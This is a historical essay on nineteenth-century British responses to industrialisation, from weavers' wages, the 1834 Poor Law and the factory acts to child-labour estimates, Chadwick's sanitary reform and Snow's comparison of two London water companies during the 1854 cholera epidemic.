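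The economic objection was that low pay showed there were too many weavers. If the law raised the price of weaving, merchants would order less of it, and some weavers would earn nothing. Higher pay would also tempt others to stay in a declining trade. Allen explains that the leading economists, Malthus and Ricardo, did not expect any rise in wages to last, because workers would respond by having more children, whose competition for jobs would push wages back down. There was also a political reason not to intervene, since few weavers could vote.

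The first objection was strong, because with so many people in the trade, a minimum wage high enough to live on would probably have put many of them out of work. But this is a reason to help weavers in some other way, not to do nothing. Senior later served on a royal commission on the weavers, which advised them in its 1841 report to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. This was good advice for the children but of little use to older weavers.

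Parliament's policy of neutrality also favoured employers. In 1824 a Commons committee recommended leaving masters and workmen at "perfect liberty" to agree on wages and hours. In its resolutions, printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the committee acknowledged that this had not been the practice. Employers had often combined to lower wages, and workers had often combined to raise them. Courts had imprisoned many workers for combining, but the committee could not find a single master who had been punished for it.

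### The New Poor Law

A weaver who could not live on his earnings could ask his parish for help. Each parish in England had to keep its poor from starving and paid for this with a local property tax. About 9% of the population received relief in a typical year. Many parishes topped up low wages, especially in the rural south. Econlib's *Politics and Welfare* explains that farmers there used relief to keep down their own wage bills.

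Ricardo, Malthus and other economists thought that guaranteed poor relief made poverty worse. They argued that it discouraged people from working hard, kept them in villages where there was no work, and encouraged them to have children they could not afford. They also argued that the tax that funded relief discouraged landowners from improving their land. In 1834 Parliament passed a reform based on a report that Senior had helped write. Able-bodied people were now supposed to enter a workhouse to get relief, and officials made workhouses unpleasant so that few would apply.

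The reform cut relief deeply in some parishes and hardly at all in others, so the economists' claims can be tested. Clark and Page (2008), in *Welfare Reform, 1834*, an early version of their study, found that spending fell from £1.07 to £0.68 a head in the more generous parishes and barely changed in the rest. If relief had only transferred money from landowners to the poor, each £1 cut from the tax should have raised land rents by £1. If it had also made workers lazy and land neglected, rents should have risen by more. After allowing for differences between parishes, Clark and Page estimated that rents rose by about 25 pence for each £1 cut. They think farmers had to raise wages to replace the lost relief. They also found that people did not leave the villages where relief fell most.

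The estimate is rough, because Clark and Page had to work out rents before 1834 from scattered plots of land. Without the allowance for differences between parishes, it falls to about £1, which would mean a simple transfer. Neither figure suggests the large gains that the reformers had promised. The published version, *Welfare reform, 1834* (2019), concludes that there is no evidence for any of the alleged costs. It also reports that in 1842 keeping someone in a workhouse cost 63% more than helping them at home. Clark also produced the wage figures most favourable to the Industrial Revolution, so he is unlikely to be biased against it.

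The reform was a large experiment on poor people, and its designers were confident about effects they had not measured. They could have tried it in a few counties first.

### Keeping machines and workers at home

Parliament declined to protect weavers from machines, but it tried to protect manufacturers from foreigners who might copy those machines. Laws passed mostly in the eighteenth century forbade skilled workers to emigrate and banned the export of textile machinery. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, shows that the ban extended to models and plans. In his chapter *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage attributes the ban to fear that foreigners would use British machines to compete with British manufacturers.

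From the start, technology and artisans left Britain despite the laws. Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma* reports that Arkwright's water frame was at work in France by 1779 and in the Netherlands by 1785, and that at least 1,000 British artisans moved to France between 1710 and 1800. Some emigrants lied to officials. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, quotes the cutler Samuel Mearbeck, who amused customs officers in Boston by saying that the blame for a false oath lies with whoever demands it.

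The bans also undermined each other. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* records an 1826 debate in which the MP Joseph Hume presented a petition from Manchester's machine makers. They had foreign orders worth £20,000 that they could not legally fill, although workmen around them were starving. Foreign agents were in the city hiring those workmen, and said they would stop if they could buy the machines. Hiring a British loom builder gave a country more than buying a loom did, because he could build more looms there and train others.

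Free traders had the better argument about restricting artisans' emigration and machine exports. Parliament let artisans emigrate in 1824, but many manufacturers still wanted to keep the machines in Britain, and officials spent years deciding which ones to license for export. Parliament lifted the export ban in 1843, by which time the French had been using water frames for 64 years.

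## The case for regulating work: the factory acts

In 1802 Parliament passed the first of the *factory acts*, which limited hours and ages of work, at first only in textile mills. The act's sponsor, Sir Robert Peel, father of the later prime minister, was one of the largest cotton manufacturers in Britain. His mills relied on parish apprentices, pauper children whom workhouses sent to live at a mill and work for their keep. William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* explains that Peel wanted a law because he had not managed to apply strict enough rules in his own factory.

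The case for protecting children was the easiest to make. The argument for free bargaining assumes that workers can judge a bargain and refuse it, and an eight-year-old could do neither. Workhouse officials bargained for the apprentices, and the parish saved money on each child who left. Parents, who often needed the wages, bargained for the other children.

Limits on adults' hours were harder to justify. The best argument for them is that competition can keep everyone working longer than they want. An owner who shortened the day in his mill would get less yarn from the same machines than his rivals did. In 1848, the economist John Stuart Mill described a similar problem among workers. Suppose everyone in a trade would earn as much for nine hours as for ten, provided they all stopped at nine. Each could still gain by working the tenth hour while the others went home, so the arrangement might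 collapse unless a law enforced it.

The campaigners had other motives. The mill owner Robert Owen believed that a child's surroundings formed its character. Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land agent and opponent of slavery, wrote to a Leeds newspaper in 1830 that children in the local mills were worse off than slaves in the colonies. Many adult workers supported a ten-hour limit for children because it would in practice shorten their own day. Some landowners enjoyed legislating against mill owners, particularly after the mill owners helped get the Corn Laws repealed in 1846. Critics reminded Lord Ashley, the evangelical aristocrat who led the campaign in Parliament from 1833, that labourers on his father's estate lived in misery.

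Ashley took over from Michael Sadler, a Tory MP who in 1832 chaired a committee on factory children. Workers told it about beatings, injuries and extremely long days. Their evidence shocked the public, but it was one-sided. Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, cites a biography of Oastler that describes how campaigners chose and coached the witnesses, and notes that even Engels thought the committee's report too biased. The government then sent commissioners to collect their own evidence, and they too recommended a law to protect children, which suggests Sadler was right about the main point.

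The table shows what the main acts required.

| Act | Whose hours it limited | Longest working day | Who enforced it | How employers evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | 12 hours | Unpaid local visitors | Mostly by ignoring it |
| 1819 | Children aged 9 to 15 in cotton mills | 12 hours | Local magistrates | Mostly by ignoring it |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most textile mills | 9 hours under age 13 (48 a week), otherwise 12 | Four paid inspectors | False ages |
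| 1844 | Under-18s and women in most textile mills | 6½ hours under age 13, otherwise 12 | Inspectors with more assistants | Staggered shifts |
| 1847 | Women and those aged 13 to 17 in the same mills | 10 hours | As in 1844 | Staggered shifts |

### Two laws with almost no enforcement

The *Factory Act 1802* required owners to whitewash their mills twice a year, give each apprentice two suits of clothes, put no more than two apprentices in a bed and provide lessons during working hours. It also banned night work for apprentices, although the largest mills had until 1804 to comply.

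To enforce these rules, the magistrates of each county had to appoint two visitors with no connection to the mills, normally a magistrate and a clergyman. The visitors could enter a mill whenever they thought fit, but they were unpaid. According to UK Parliament's account of the act, they often knew the owners socially. The fine for breaking the rules was between £2 and £5.

According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, magistrates in many counties appointed visitors after the act passed, but appointments tailed off and the visitors rarely reported. Owners were supposed to register their mills every year, but more and more of them failed to. Peel was one of the few who kept registering. The act also became less relevant as steam power spread, because steam-powered mills in towns could hire children from local families, and the act did not limit those children's hours.

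In 1815, with Owen's support, Peel tried again, proposing a law to cover all children in factories. After four years of inquiries and delay, Parliament passed a weaker law that covered only cotton mills. It banned work under the age of nine and limited older children to twelve hours a day, but it provided no inspectors.

Innes argues that the 1802 act, though easy to dismiss as a failure, mattered because Parliament had conceded that factory conditions were its business. Later campaigners could treat that question as settled and argue only about how far regulation should go and how to make it work. Historians often begin with the *Factories Act 1833*, but its wording supports Innes's view. The clause creating inspectors begins by referring to the visitors of 1802 and states that owners had evaded the law partly because nobody had a specific duty to enforce it.

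But this precedent did little for children in the meantime. Parliament took 31 years to act on the lesson, and by then a child apprentice of 1802 could have had children of their own working in a mill. It is also unclear how much Peel's act hastened or delayed the arrival of inspectors. The campaigns after 1815 suggest that it did not delay a better law by making the problem look solved, as ineffective laws can.

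### How the 1833 Act worked

Oastler and Ashley wanted a ten-hour day, but the government's 1833 act did not grant one. It limited only young children to about eight hours a day, so a mill could use two sets of children in turn and keep its adults working as long as before. The act's main innovation was a way to check whether owners obeyed it.

Before starting work, a child had to appear before a surgeon or physician, who certified that the child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. An inspector or magistrate had to countersign the certificate within three months. Every Monday after that, the child had to bring the employer a schoolmaster's ticket showing two hours of school on each of six days in the previous week. Inspectors could order the mill to keep a register of its children, their hours and their absences.

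The four inspectors could enter any mill by day or night while it was running, question anyone there under oath and copy the registers. They could also write binding rules and sit as magistrates, so one inspector could discover an offence, try the case and set the fine, and the owner could rarely appeal. The inspectors had to meet at least twice a year to make their rules consistent, and each had to report to the government twice a year on the state of the mills and the children in them.

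The four inspectors had great power on paper, but they had about 4,000 mills to inspect, according to UK Parliament. Their eight assistants could enter a mill's office or schoolroom but not the rooms where people worked. The act required schooling but did not fund it. Surgeons could do little more than guess a child's age, because England did not register births nationally until 1837, and parents who needed the money had good reason to say that a child was older.

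The fines were also low, ranging from £1 to £20, and an owner could be fined only once a day for each kind of offence, so overworking fifty children cost no more than overworking one. Penalties were still low decades later. The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* includes an 1862 case in which a Welsh mill owner, Mary Jones, was charged with employing three young people after six in the evening. She paid a £1 fine and £1 in costs, and the inspectors dropped two of the charges. They also published her name and address and the magistrates' names, which may have worried some owners more than the fine.

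### Leonard Horner and the next acts

Leonard Horner was the most influential of the inspectors. A former linen merchant and a respected geologist, he oversaw the mills of Lancashire from 1836 until 1859. In *Leonard Horner*, Martin portrays him as energetic and rather autocratic. He dined with the leading manufacturers on his tours. He preferred warnings and promises to prosecutions, partly because many magistrates owned mills and could acquit an owner on a technicality, impose a trivial fine or overlook the intimidation of witnesses.

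In one report, which The Peel Web reproduces, Horner wrote that most mills observed the main provisions fairly well, but that he had to prosecute many others. He expected little improvement until Parliament corrected the law. He spent much of his career pressing for corrections, and sent ministers draft bills whether or not they had asked for them.

The *Factories Act 1844* dealt with many of the problems the inspectors had found. It let them appoint the surgeons who certified ages, and it excluded any surgeon with a financial interest in a mill. When another doctor signed a certificate, a magistrate could no longer countersign it if he, or his father, son or brother, owned a mill. The inspectors' assistants gained the right to enter every part of a factory, and anyone opening a new mill had to notify the inspectors within a month. In return, the inspectors lost their powers to make rules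 and try cases. Martin notes that they had asked for some of these cuts themselves.

The act also cut the working day of children under 13 to six and a half hours and required three hours of school. People called these children *half-timers*. Parliament lowered the minimum working age from nine to eight as a concession to employers. The act made owners put guards around dangerous machinery and, for the first time, limited women's hours.

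Ashley still wanted a ten-hour limit, and *factory reform in 1840s revised version* (richardjohnbr, 2011) describes his unsuccessful attempts to add one to bills in 1838, 1839 and 1841. The ten-hour law finally passed in 1847, but it still let women and teenagers work at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. Employers soon found that they could run a mill for fifteen hours, give workers different starting times and breaks, and claim that nobody had worked more than ten. An inspector who found a girl at her machine at eight in the evening had no way to tell when she had started. In 1850 a court ruled that this practice, which opponents called the "false relay" system, was legal.

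Later that year, Parliament restricted women and teenagers to working between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. if the mill chose, with an hour and a half for meals. This allowed ten and a half hours of work, so workers gave up half an hour a day in exchange for a rule that an inspector could check by looking at a clock. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* explains that the new rule left out children, who could stay to help the men after the women had gone. Parliament corrected this in 1853, 38 years after Owen first proposed a similar programme.

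Most historians accept that the inspectors helped to bring about these changes. Bartrip (1982), in *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875*, quotes one historian who wrote that they "played a leading role in legislation, including the development of their own powers". But the process depended heavily on the people involved. Martin describes the inspector for Scotland, James Stuart, as lax and possibly corrupt. The process could also be reversed. In 1856, Parliament relaxed the rules on guarding machinery after mill owners had formed an association to fight them.

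### Did fewer children work?

The inspectors' counts of children in textile factories suggest that the act worked quickly. The number under 13 fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, or from 15.9% of the workforce to 7.9%. Nardinelli points out that the inspectors made the 1835 count before they began enforcing the act, so the two figures are a reasonable before-and-after comparison. But he credits most of the long decline in child labour to technology and rising incomes, and on this view the acts mostly hastened a change that was already happening. Steam mills employed a smaller proportion of children than water mills did, and a new spinning machine, the self-acting mule, reduced the need for them further. As men's wages rose, fewer families had to send young children to work.

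The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle reports that children under 13 made up 4.6% of cotton workers in 1850 but 10.4% in 1869, although machines had improved and the law was still in force. Nardinelli describes another jump in 1874. Parliament was raising the minimum age but exempted children who already had jobs, so many parents sent theirs to the mill early.

*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) questions whether the fall of the 1830s happened at all. A search for factory records that named individual children found good ones for only two businesses, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire. These records existed because the factory acts required them. The paper takes the children on the school registers during the week of the 1851 census, uses the age certificates to find their parents' names and addresses, and then looks for the same children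 in the census.

| | Half-timers on the registers | Found in the census | Census gives a mill job | Census gives no job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strutt mills | 174 | 153 | 96 | 57 |
| Quarry Bank | 34 | 31 | 20 | 11 |
| Both | 208 | 184 | 116 | 68 |

The census listed nearly all of the 68 as "scholars". They tended to be younger than the children with recorded jobs, and most had older siblings whose work was recorded. Their parents may have seen a younger child's work as a small supplement to the family income rather than a proper job.

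*Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution* (You and Tertzakian, 2026) concludes that the census missed about a third of child workers, so its figures should be multiplied by 3/2. The census recorded about 48,000 children aged 8 to 12 in textiles, including 20,000 in cotton. Correcting only the cotton figure raises the textile total to 58,000, about the same as the inspectors' figure for 1835. Correcting the figure for all textiles raises the total to 72,000, much higher than the inspectors' figure. The paper uses the lower estimate, "nearly 60,000".

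If anything, the rounding makes the correction too small. The census missed 37% of the traced children, and using that exact proportion would raise the range to between 59,000 and 76,000. A second method puts the number of children in cotton at about 34,000, compared with about 30,000 by the first. It applies Quarry Bank's ratio of one half-timer to every four and a half men to the whole industry.

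The other assumptions are less secure. Both businesses were large, well run and unusually careful with records, and they dominated the villages around them. Their half-timers did go to school, so calling them scholars was partly true. Parents in Manchester may have been less likely to call a working child a scholar, or more likely to hide a child who was working illegally. You and Tertzakian argue that the size of a mill should not affect how parents filled in a census form, which is plausible but untested. Their method can also find only children whose work the census missed, not those it listed as cotton workers who had left the mill.

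A more serious problem is that the census and the inspectors counted different groups of children. The census included children who worked in textiles at home, such as those who wound yarn for hand-loom weavers, while the inspectors counted only those in factories. The inspectors also covered Scotland and Ireland, while the corrected figures are for England and Wales. These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody knows how far they cancel out.

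The textile factory workforce also grew, from about 350,000 in 1835, as the inspectors' figures imply, to almost 600,000 in their 1850 return. About 500,000 of the workers in 1850 were in England and Wales. The corrected totals for children are 12% to 15% of that 500,000, compared with a share of 15.9% in 1835. So the number of children may have been as high as ever while their share of the workforce fell a little.

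The number of child workers may still have fallen between 1835 and 1838, when the inspectors started work, and then recovered as the industry grew. The Strutt records don't settle the question, because the series begins in 1838. Children were 18% of the workers there in 1838, 22% in 1841 and 11.5% in 1844, and their number then held steady until about 1860. The inspectors' figure for 1838 is also doubtful, because once the law restricted children under 13, a twelve-year-old who passed for thirteen could work a full day and was no longer counted as a child. Some of the 23,000 missing children were probably still at work but recorded as thirteen.

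The argument about technology in You and Tertzakian is more convincing. Quarry Bank had some of the latest machinery, and by 1851 no children worked in three of its spinning rooms, where better machines broke fewer threads. But 36 children worked half-time elsewhere in the mill. Sixteen wound yarn, eleven worked at the spinning mules and nine helped with carding, which prepares raw cotton for spinning. The new machines had moved children to other tasks but had not made their labour unnecessary.

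### Hours and schooling

The acts of 1833 and 1844 let children keep working in factories, from the age of nine and later eight, provided they worked shorter hours and went to school. The shorter day could even increase the number of children employed, because a mill that had used one child all day now needed one for the morning and another for the afternoon. To show hours as well as jobs, the next table multiplies the estimates by a rough figure for a child's working day, assuming twelve hours before inspectors began enforcing the law and the legal maximum afterwards.

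| Year and source | Children under 13 | Hours per child per day | Total child hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1835, inspectors | 56,000 | 12 | 672,000 |
| 1838, inspectors | 33,000 | 8 | 264,000 |
| 1851, corrected census, lower figure | 58,000 | 6½ | 377,000 |
| 1851, corrected census, higher figure | 72,000 | 6½ | 468,000 |

The factory acts' clearest achievement was to reduce children's working hours. Even on the highest estimate of how many children worked, their total hours fell by 30% between 1835 and 1851. Many owners cheated, so the real fall was smaller. But technology and rising incomes do not explain why a child's day would shrink to almost exactly the legal limit in mills such as Quarry Bank, which organised half-timers' work around the school register.

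Families bore some of the cost of the factory acts. A half-timer at Quarry Bank earned 1s 3d a week in 1851, while a child starting full-time work earned 2s 6d. A household that depended on a ten-year-old's wages lost money it could not easily replace, which is one reason parents lied about their children's ages. Parents could also face a £1 fine, equal to sixteen weeks of a half-timer's pay.

In return the children got some education. Its quality is hard to judge, since the 1833 Act let inspectors reject incompetent teachers but did not pay for better ones. Hardly anybody argued that children should have time to play, and the Victorian Web's *Child Labour and Education Reform* describes the half-time system as a compromise between a child's usefulness as a wage earner and the wish for disciplined, moral subjects.

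The best evidence that such schooling could matter comes from coal mining. An 1860 act allowed boys of ten and eleven to work in the mines only if they could read and write or were attending school. Milner (2026), in *The Long-term Effects of Child Labour Legislation*, traced miners' children from one census to the next and found that the act increased their education, and that as adults they were significantly more likely to have highly skilled jobs. Cotton mills differed from mines, and nobody has yet traced half-timers in the same way, but Milner's result makes it more likely that the factory acts had benefits that a count of child workers would not show.

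Most working children got none of these benefits. In the 1851 census, only 17% of working children aged 8 to 12 had jobs in textiles. The other 83% worked in farming, domestic service, running errands and other trades that the factory acts did not cover. Parliament started with textile mills because the children there worked together in large buildings, where reformers and inspectors could see and count them. It did not extend the acts to most other manufacturing until the 1860s and 1870s.

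### Did large mills gain from the 1833 Act?

Martin describes most textile manufacturers as hostile or ambivalent towards the 1833 Act. But Marvel's *Factory Regulation* (1977) argued that some of the biggest had good reason to want it. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) summarises the argument. Large mills generally used steam, while smaller mills used water and relied more on children. When a drought or flood stopped the wheel, a water mill needed long days afterwards to catch up. Limiting children's hours would raise these small mills' costs and cut their output, leaving more of the market to larger rivals. This would help explain why Parliament passed a humane factory law in 1833 and a harsh Poor Law a year later.

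Several facts fit this account. Nardinelli estimates that children made up about 21% of workers in water-powered mills in 1835 and 14% in steam-powered ones. The act let water mills make up lost time, but only three hours a week and within six months. A mill that stood idle for two weeks would lose 138 hours and could recover about 78. Manufacturers certainly influenced other parts of the law. Silk mills employed the highest proportion of children, and Parliament exempted them from most of the rules on child labour.

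At the two mills that You and Tertzakian studied, size seems to have mattered more than steam in whether a mill kept employing children. Quarry Bank had a huge water wheel, and the Strutts did not adopt steam until the 1850s, but both businesses kept employing many children. They could afford to run schools and were able to organise children into shifts, which would have been much harder for a small mill.

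Even if Marvel is right about the motives, the act may have been good for children. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* describes the small mills and water mills as the worst in every respect and already losing to steam. Putting them out of business sooner would have ended some of the worst treatment, but it would also have deprived some families of their only nearby source of wages. The owners of the large mills had no particular reason to care about either effect.

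### Restricting women's hours

The 1844 Act gave women of any age the same twelve-hour limit as teenagers, and the 1847 Act cut it to ten. This brought back the argument about free bargaining in a stronger form, because women could judge a bargain as well as men could. In 1848 Mill objected to a law that treated them like children. He thought that if a husband could force his wife to work and take her wages, the remedy was to give her control of her earnings. Married women did not gain that right until 1870.

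Another objection was practical. If an employer could use a man for fourteen hours but a woman for only ten, he had a reason to hire the man. Male workers who campaigned for the limit might therefore gain both a shorter day and less competition for jobs, and women had no vote with which to object.

Women's employment in textile mills seems to have suffered little. Men and women did different parts of the same process, so a mill could not easily run without the women, and ten and a half hours soon became the usual day for men as well. In the spring of 1851, women held 205 of the 406 jobs at Quarry Bank. In coal mining, protection was much worse for the people it was supposed to help. Parliament banned women and girls from working underground in 1842, and those who had earned their living there had to find other work.

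## The case for public works: sanitary reform

The factory acts protected some workers for part of the day, but everyone in an industrial town drank its water, and many children died from it before they were old enough to work in a mill. The sanitary reformers wanted public authorities to build waterworks, drains and sewers for whole towns. Their campaign probably saved more lives than any other response to industrialisation. But they misunderstood how disease spreads, and during a cholera epidemic their early work in London washed more sewage into the Thames, which people drank from.

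### Why industrial towns were deadly

William Farr, who compiled the national statistics of births and deaths, calculated life expectancy at birth from figures for 1841. It was 45 years in Surrey, which was then mostly rural, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. Liverpool's average was so low because many children died before the age of five. Someone who reached 20 could expect to live for decades more.

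According to Harris and Hinde's *Sanitary investment and the decline of urban mortality in England and Wales* (2018), national life expectancy was about 41 years in the early 1840s. The share of people living in towns of more than 2,500 rose from about 35% in 1801 to 79% just before the First World War. If towns had stayed as deadly as they were in 1841, this shift alone would have lowered national life expectancy. Instead it rose to about 53, so something must have made towns much safer.

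The main danger was excrement. Before houses had drains, household waste went into cesspools, which were pits under or behind the building. One cesspool behind a cottage does little harm, but hundreds around a shared well will poison it. According to AIM25, a catalogue of London archives, the city's sewage collected in cesspools, in open ditches and even on the ground, and fouled the water supply.

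People catch cholera, typhoid and dysentery mainly by swallowing traces of an infected person's excrement in water or on food. Crowded rooms helped spread tuberculosis and scarlet fever through the air, and typhus through lice. Cholera first reached Britain in 1831. It killed fewer people over the century than the everyday diseases, but it could kill a healthy adult within a day, which made it much harder for a government to ignore.

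### Chadwick's report

In 1842 Edwin Chadwick, a lawyer who had helped design the New Poor Law and worked on the 1833 factory inquiry, published his *Report on the Sanitary Condition of the Labouring Population*. Its subject was the "removable circumstances" that made poor people ill. He had inspected some of the worst housing in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Manchester and Leeds, and collected reports from doctors and officials across Britain.

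His most striking figures were average ages at death, some of which The Peel Web reproduces. Labourers died at an average age of 15 in Liverpool, 17 in Manchester and 19 in Leeds, while gentlemen and professional people in those towns died at 35, 38 and 44. Labourers in Rutland, a farming county, died in their late thirties on average, later than gentlemen and professional people in Liverpool.

Chadwick calculated these numbers by adding up the ages of everyone who had died and dividing by the number of deaths, as Hanley (2002) explains in *Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics*. They are therefore not life expectancies, and they depend on how many children a place has. Suppose that in each of two towns of 10,000 people, one in ten children under five dies each year, at an average age of one, and one in fifty of everyone else dies, at an average age of 50.

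| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Children under five | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths of children under five | 100 | 200 |
| Other deaths | 180 | 160 |
| Average age at death | 32.5 | 22.8 |

A town with a younger population can have an average age at death almost ten years lower than another town's, even if it is no more dangerous at any age. Manufacturing towns had young populations, so Chadwick's figures probably exaggerated their danger. Farr pointed out the flaw almost at once, but his own calculations, which took account of the ages of the living, still showed a very large gap in mortality between Liverpool and Surrey.

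Hanley traces the figures to Chadwick's argument with William Pulteney Alison, a professor of medicine at Edinburgh. Alison believed that poverty did most to spread fever, while Chadwick blamed filth. If Alison was right, the obvious remedy was more generous poor relief, but the New Poor Law was meant to restrict relief. Chadwick replied that Rutland's farm labourers were among the worst-paid workers in the country, yet by his figures they lived about twice as long as Manchester's factory workers.

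This was a good argument against the idea that low wages alone explained the deaths, but it did not show that poverty was harmless. In each of Chadwick's three towns, labourers died on average at least twenty years younger than gentlemen, as Alison would have predicted. Poor families were short of money in both Rutland and Manchester, but in Manchester they also had to rent rooms near cesspools because they could not afford better ones.

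Chadwick also argued that disease was expensive. In a letter to the minister Lord John Russell, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Edwin Chadwick*, the Poor Law Commission explained that infectious disease threw labourers suddenly into destitution. The parish then had to support the family, and if the man died it might have to keep his widow and orphans. Money spent on drains would therefore reduce the cost of poor relief. This gave taxpayers a reason to support reform even if they cared little about labourers, though they would pay for the drains years before they saw the savings.

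Like most doctors of his time, Chadwick accepted the miasma theory, the belief that foul air from filth causes disease. In 1846 he told a parliamentary committee that all smell was disease. The theory was wrong but reasonable, because the smelliest districts did have the most illness. The History of London's *The Great Stink* points out that anyone could notice a bad smell, but contaminated water looked clean without a microscope.

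The remedy that followed was to get filth away from houses before it could rot. Chadwick wanted piped water in every house to flush waste down narrow drains into sewers, which would carry it out of town. Most of this plan is also sound under the modern theory of disease, except that Chadwick did not much care where the sewers emptied, as long as it was too far away for people to smell.

### Sewage in the drinking water

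Chadwick got his first chance to act in London. In late 1847 the government replaced most of the city's local sewer authorities with a single Metropolitan Commission of Sewers, and Chadwick chose most of its members. Its surveyors found the old sewers clogged. Austin and Smith's *Descriptive Report on the State of the Sewers* (March 1849) describes "the foulest deposit" even under the expensive squares near Hyde Park, and warns that flushing might make some sewers collapse.

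People who believed in miasma saw these deposits as an emergency, because gas from them rose into streets and houses. The commission had its workers flush them into the Thames. It also pressed householders to give up cesspools and connect their drains to the sewers, and the growing number of flush toilets added more waste. In *London Labour and the London Poor* (1851), the journalist Henry Mayhew put the sewage entering the river at 9.5 million cubic feet a day, enough to fill more than a hundred Olympic swimming pools.

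Water companies were pumping drinking water from the same river. According to The History of London, one of them had assured a royal commission that probably no spring was as pure as Thames water.

Cholera returned to London in the autumn of 1848, and in 1849 it killed 14,137 people, or 62 in every 10,000. The rate was 8 in Hampstead, on a hill to the north, and 181 in St Olave, beside the river in Southwark. John Snow, a London doctor, noticed that two water companies, the Lambeth and the Southwark and Vauxhall, supplied all the worst districts, and that both took their water from the Thames where it was full of sewage. The Chelsea Company also used a polluted stretch of the river, but it filtered the water and let it settle before supplying it. In Belgrave, one of its districts, the death rate was 28.

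But this comparison was far from conclusive, because Belgrave was rich, while Southwark was poor and lay low beside the river. Farr thought at the time that the height of the ground explained much of the pattern.

### Snow's comparison of two water companies

Snow had argued since 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing something. In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*, he reasoned that because the illness begins in the gut, its cause must enter through the mouth. He thought it multiplied in the gut, left in the patient's excrement and reached other people on unwashed hands, on soiled bedding, or through sewers that emptied into a town's water supply. This also explained why doctors who only visited patients usually escaped the disease, while relatives who nursed them and ate in the same room often did not.

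A change in south London's water supply let Snow test the idea. The Lambeth Company and the Southwark and Vauxhall Company had once competed for customers, so both had pipes in the same streets, and next-door neighbours might have different suppliers because of a choice a landlord had made years before. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake upriver to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company went on pumping at Battersea. About 300,000 people lived in the districts where both companies supplied water, and most of them had not chosen their supplier.

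In *Cholera and the Water Supply*, Snow credits Farr with noticing the first sign of a difference, during a small cholera epidemic in 1853. In 1849, when both companies supplied foul water, the parish of Christchurch had suffered slightly more than neighbouring St Saviour. By 1853 most of Christchurch had the new Lambeth water, and 7 people died there, or 43 in every 100,000, compared with 45, or 227 in every 100,000, in St Saviour, which the Southwark and Vauxhall supplied.

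When cholera came back in July 1854, Snow got the addresses of the dead from the General Register Office, where Farr worked, and visited the houses to find out which company supplied their water. Many tenants didn't know, because their landlords paid the bill. Snow could tell from a sample, since the Southwark and Vauxhall water contained forty times as much salt and turned cloudy when he added silver nitrate. A colleague, John Joseph Whiting, visited some of the districts that only the Southwark and Vauxhall supplied. Snow is better known for tracing an outbreak that September to a pump in Broad Street, but he made the south London study the centrepiece of his book, as Brody, Rip and colleagues point out in *Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street*.

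The Southwark and Vauxhall supplied 40,046 houses and the Lambeth 26,107. Snow's count ran to 26 August, and local registrars then recorded the water supply for each death until mid-October. The next table combines the two death counts and shows death rates based on the number of houses.

| Period in 1854 | Deaths, Southwark and Vauxhall | Deaths, Lambeth | Deaths per 10,000 houses, Southwark and Vauxhall | Deaths per 10,000 houses, Lambeth | Ratio of rates |
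|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July to 5 August | 286 | 14 | 71 | 5 | 13 |
| 6 to 26 August | 977 | 84 | 244 | 32 | 8 |
| 27 August to 14 October | 2,353 | 302 | 588 | 116 | 5 |
| Whole period | 3,616 | 400 | 903 | 153 | 6 |

Snow expected the ratio to fall as the epidemic grew. At first nearly everyone who caught cholera got it from the river, but later the disease also spread from person to person, whatever water they drank.

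The comparison is weakened because Snow knew how many houses each company supplied in total, but not how many it supplied in the mixed streets. The Southwark and Vauxhall total therefore includes poor riverside districts such as Bermondsey, where the Lambeth had no customers and where cholera might have been worse anyway. Snow did not know how many people lived in each house either. In 1856 the *Report on the Last Two Cholera-Epidemics of London*, by the government's chief medical adviser, John Simon, put the ratio at three and a half. Snow replied in *Cholera and the water supply*, published in The Times, that it was six. Even Simon's figure is much too large to be chance, and differences in wealth are an unlikely explanation when so many of the customers were neighbours.

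The table also allows a rough estimate of how many people the sewage in the water killed. If the Southwark and Vauxhall's customers had died at the same rate as the Lambeth's, about 600 would have died instead of 3,616, so the foul water killed about 3,000 of them in fourteen weeks. Vauxhall History puts the whole epidemic's death toll at 10,738. In 1849 both companies supplied foul water, and if it did as much harm per house then, it killed about 5,000 of their customers. Using Simon's lower ratio reduces the estimates of 3,000 and 5,000 to about 2,600 and 4,300.

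Nobody has measured how many of the 1849 deaths the sewer commission caused. Most would probably have happened anyway, because London's sewers had been emptying into the Thames for decades. The flushing must have made the river dirtier, but closing cesspools may have made some wells safer. The commission was wrong to send more sewage into the river before the water companies had moved their intakes, though under the miasma theory it had no strong reason to wait.

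### Correcting a wrong theory

John Sutherland, a government medical inspector, thought that if the water was bad for people, they should stop drinking it, and that the dispute over how it did harm was of no practical value. He had a point, because people who blamed disease on smells and people who blamed it on swallowing excrement could agree on emptying cesspools, draining streets and piping in cleaner water. Parliament ordered London's water companies to stop taking water from the tidal Thames in 1852, two years before Snow's survey.

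Snow thought the mechanism of disease mattered a great deal, and it did matter for deciding where sewers should empty. If foul air causes disease, a river is a good place for sewage because it carries the smell away, but if people catch disease by swallowing sewage, this endangers anyone who drinks the water downstream. Chadwick was therefore right to remove sewage from houses, but his remedy was dangerous where the sewers emptied into drinking water.

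Reformers could find this out only because registrars in England and Wales had recorded where each person died, and of what, since 1837. Snow could therefore get the addresses of the dead while the epidemic was still going on. Without those records, nobody could have learned anything by comparing the few hundred thousand people who drank the two kinds of water.

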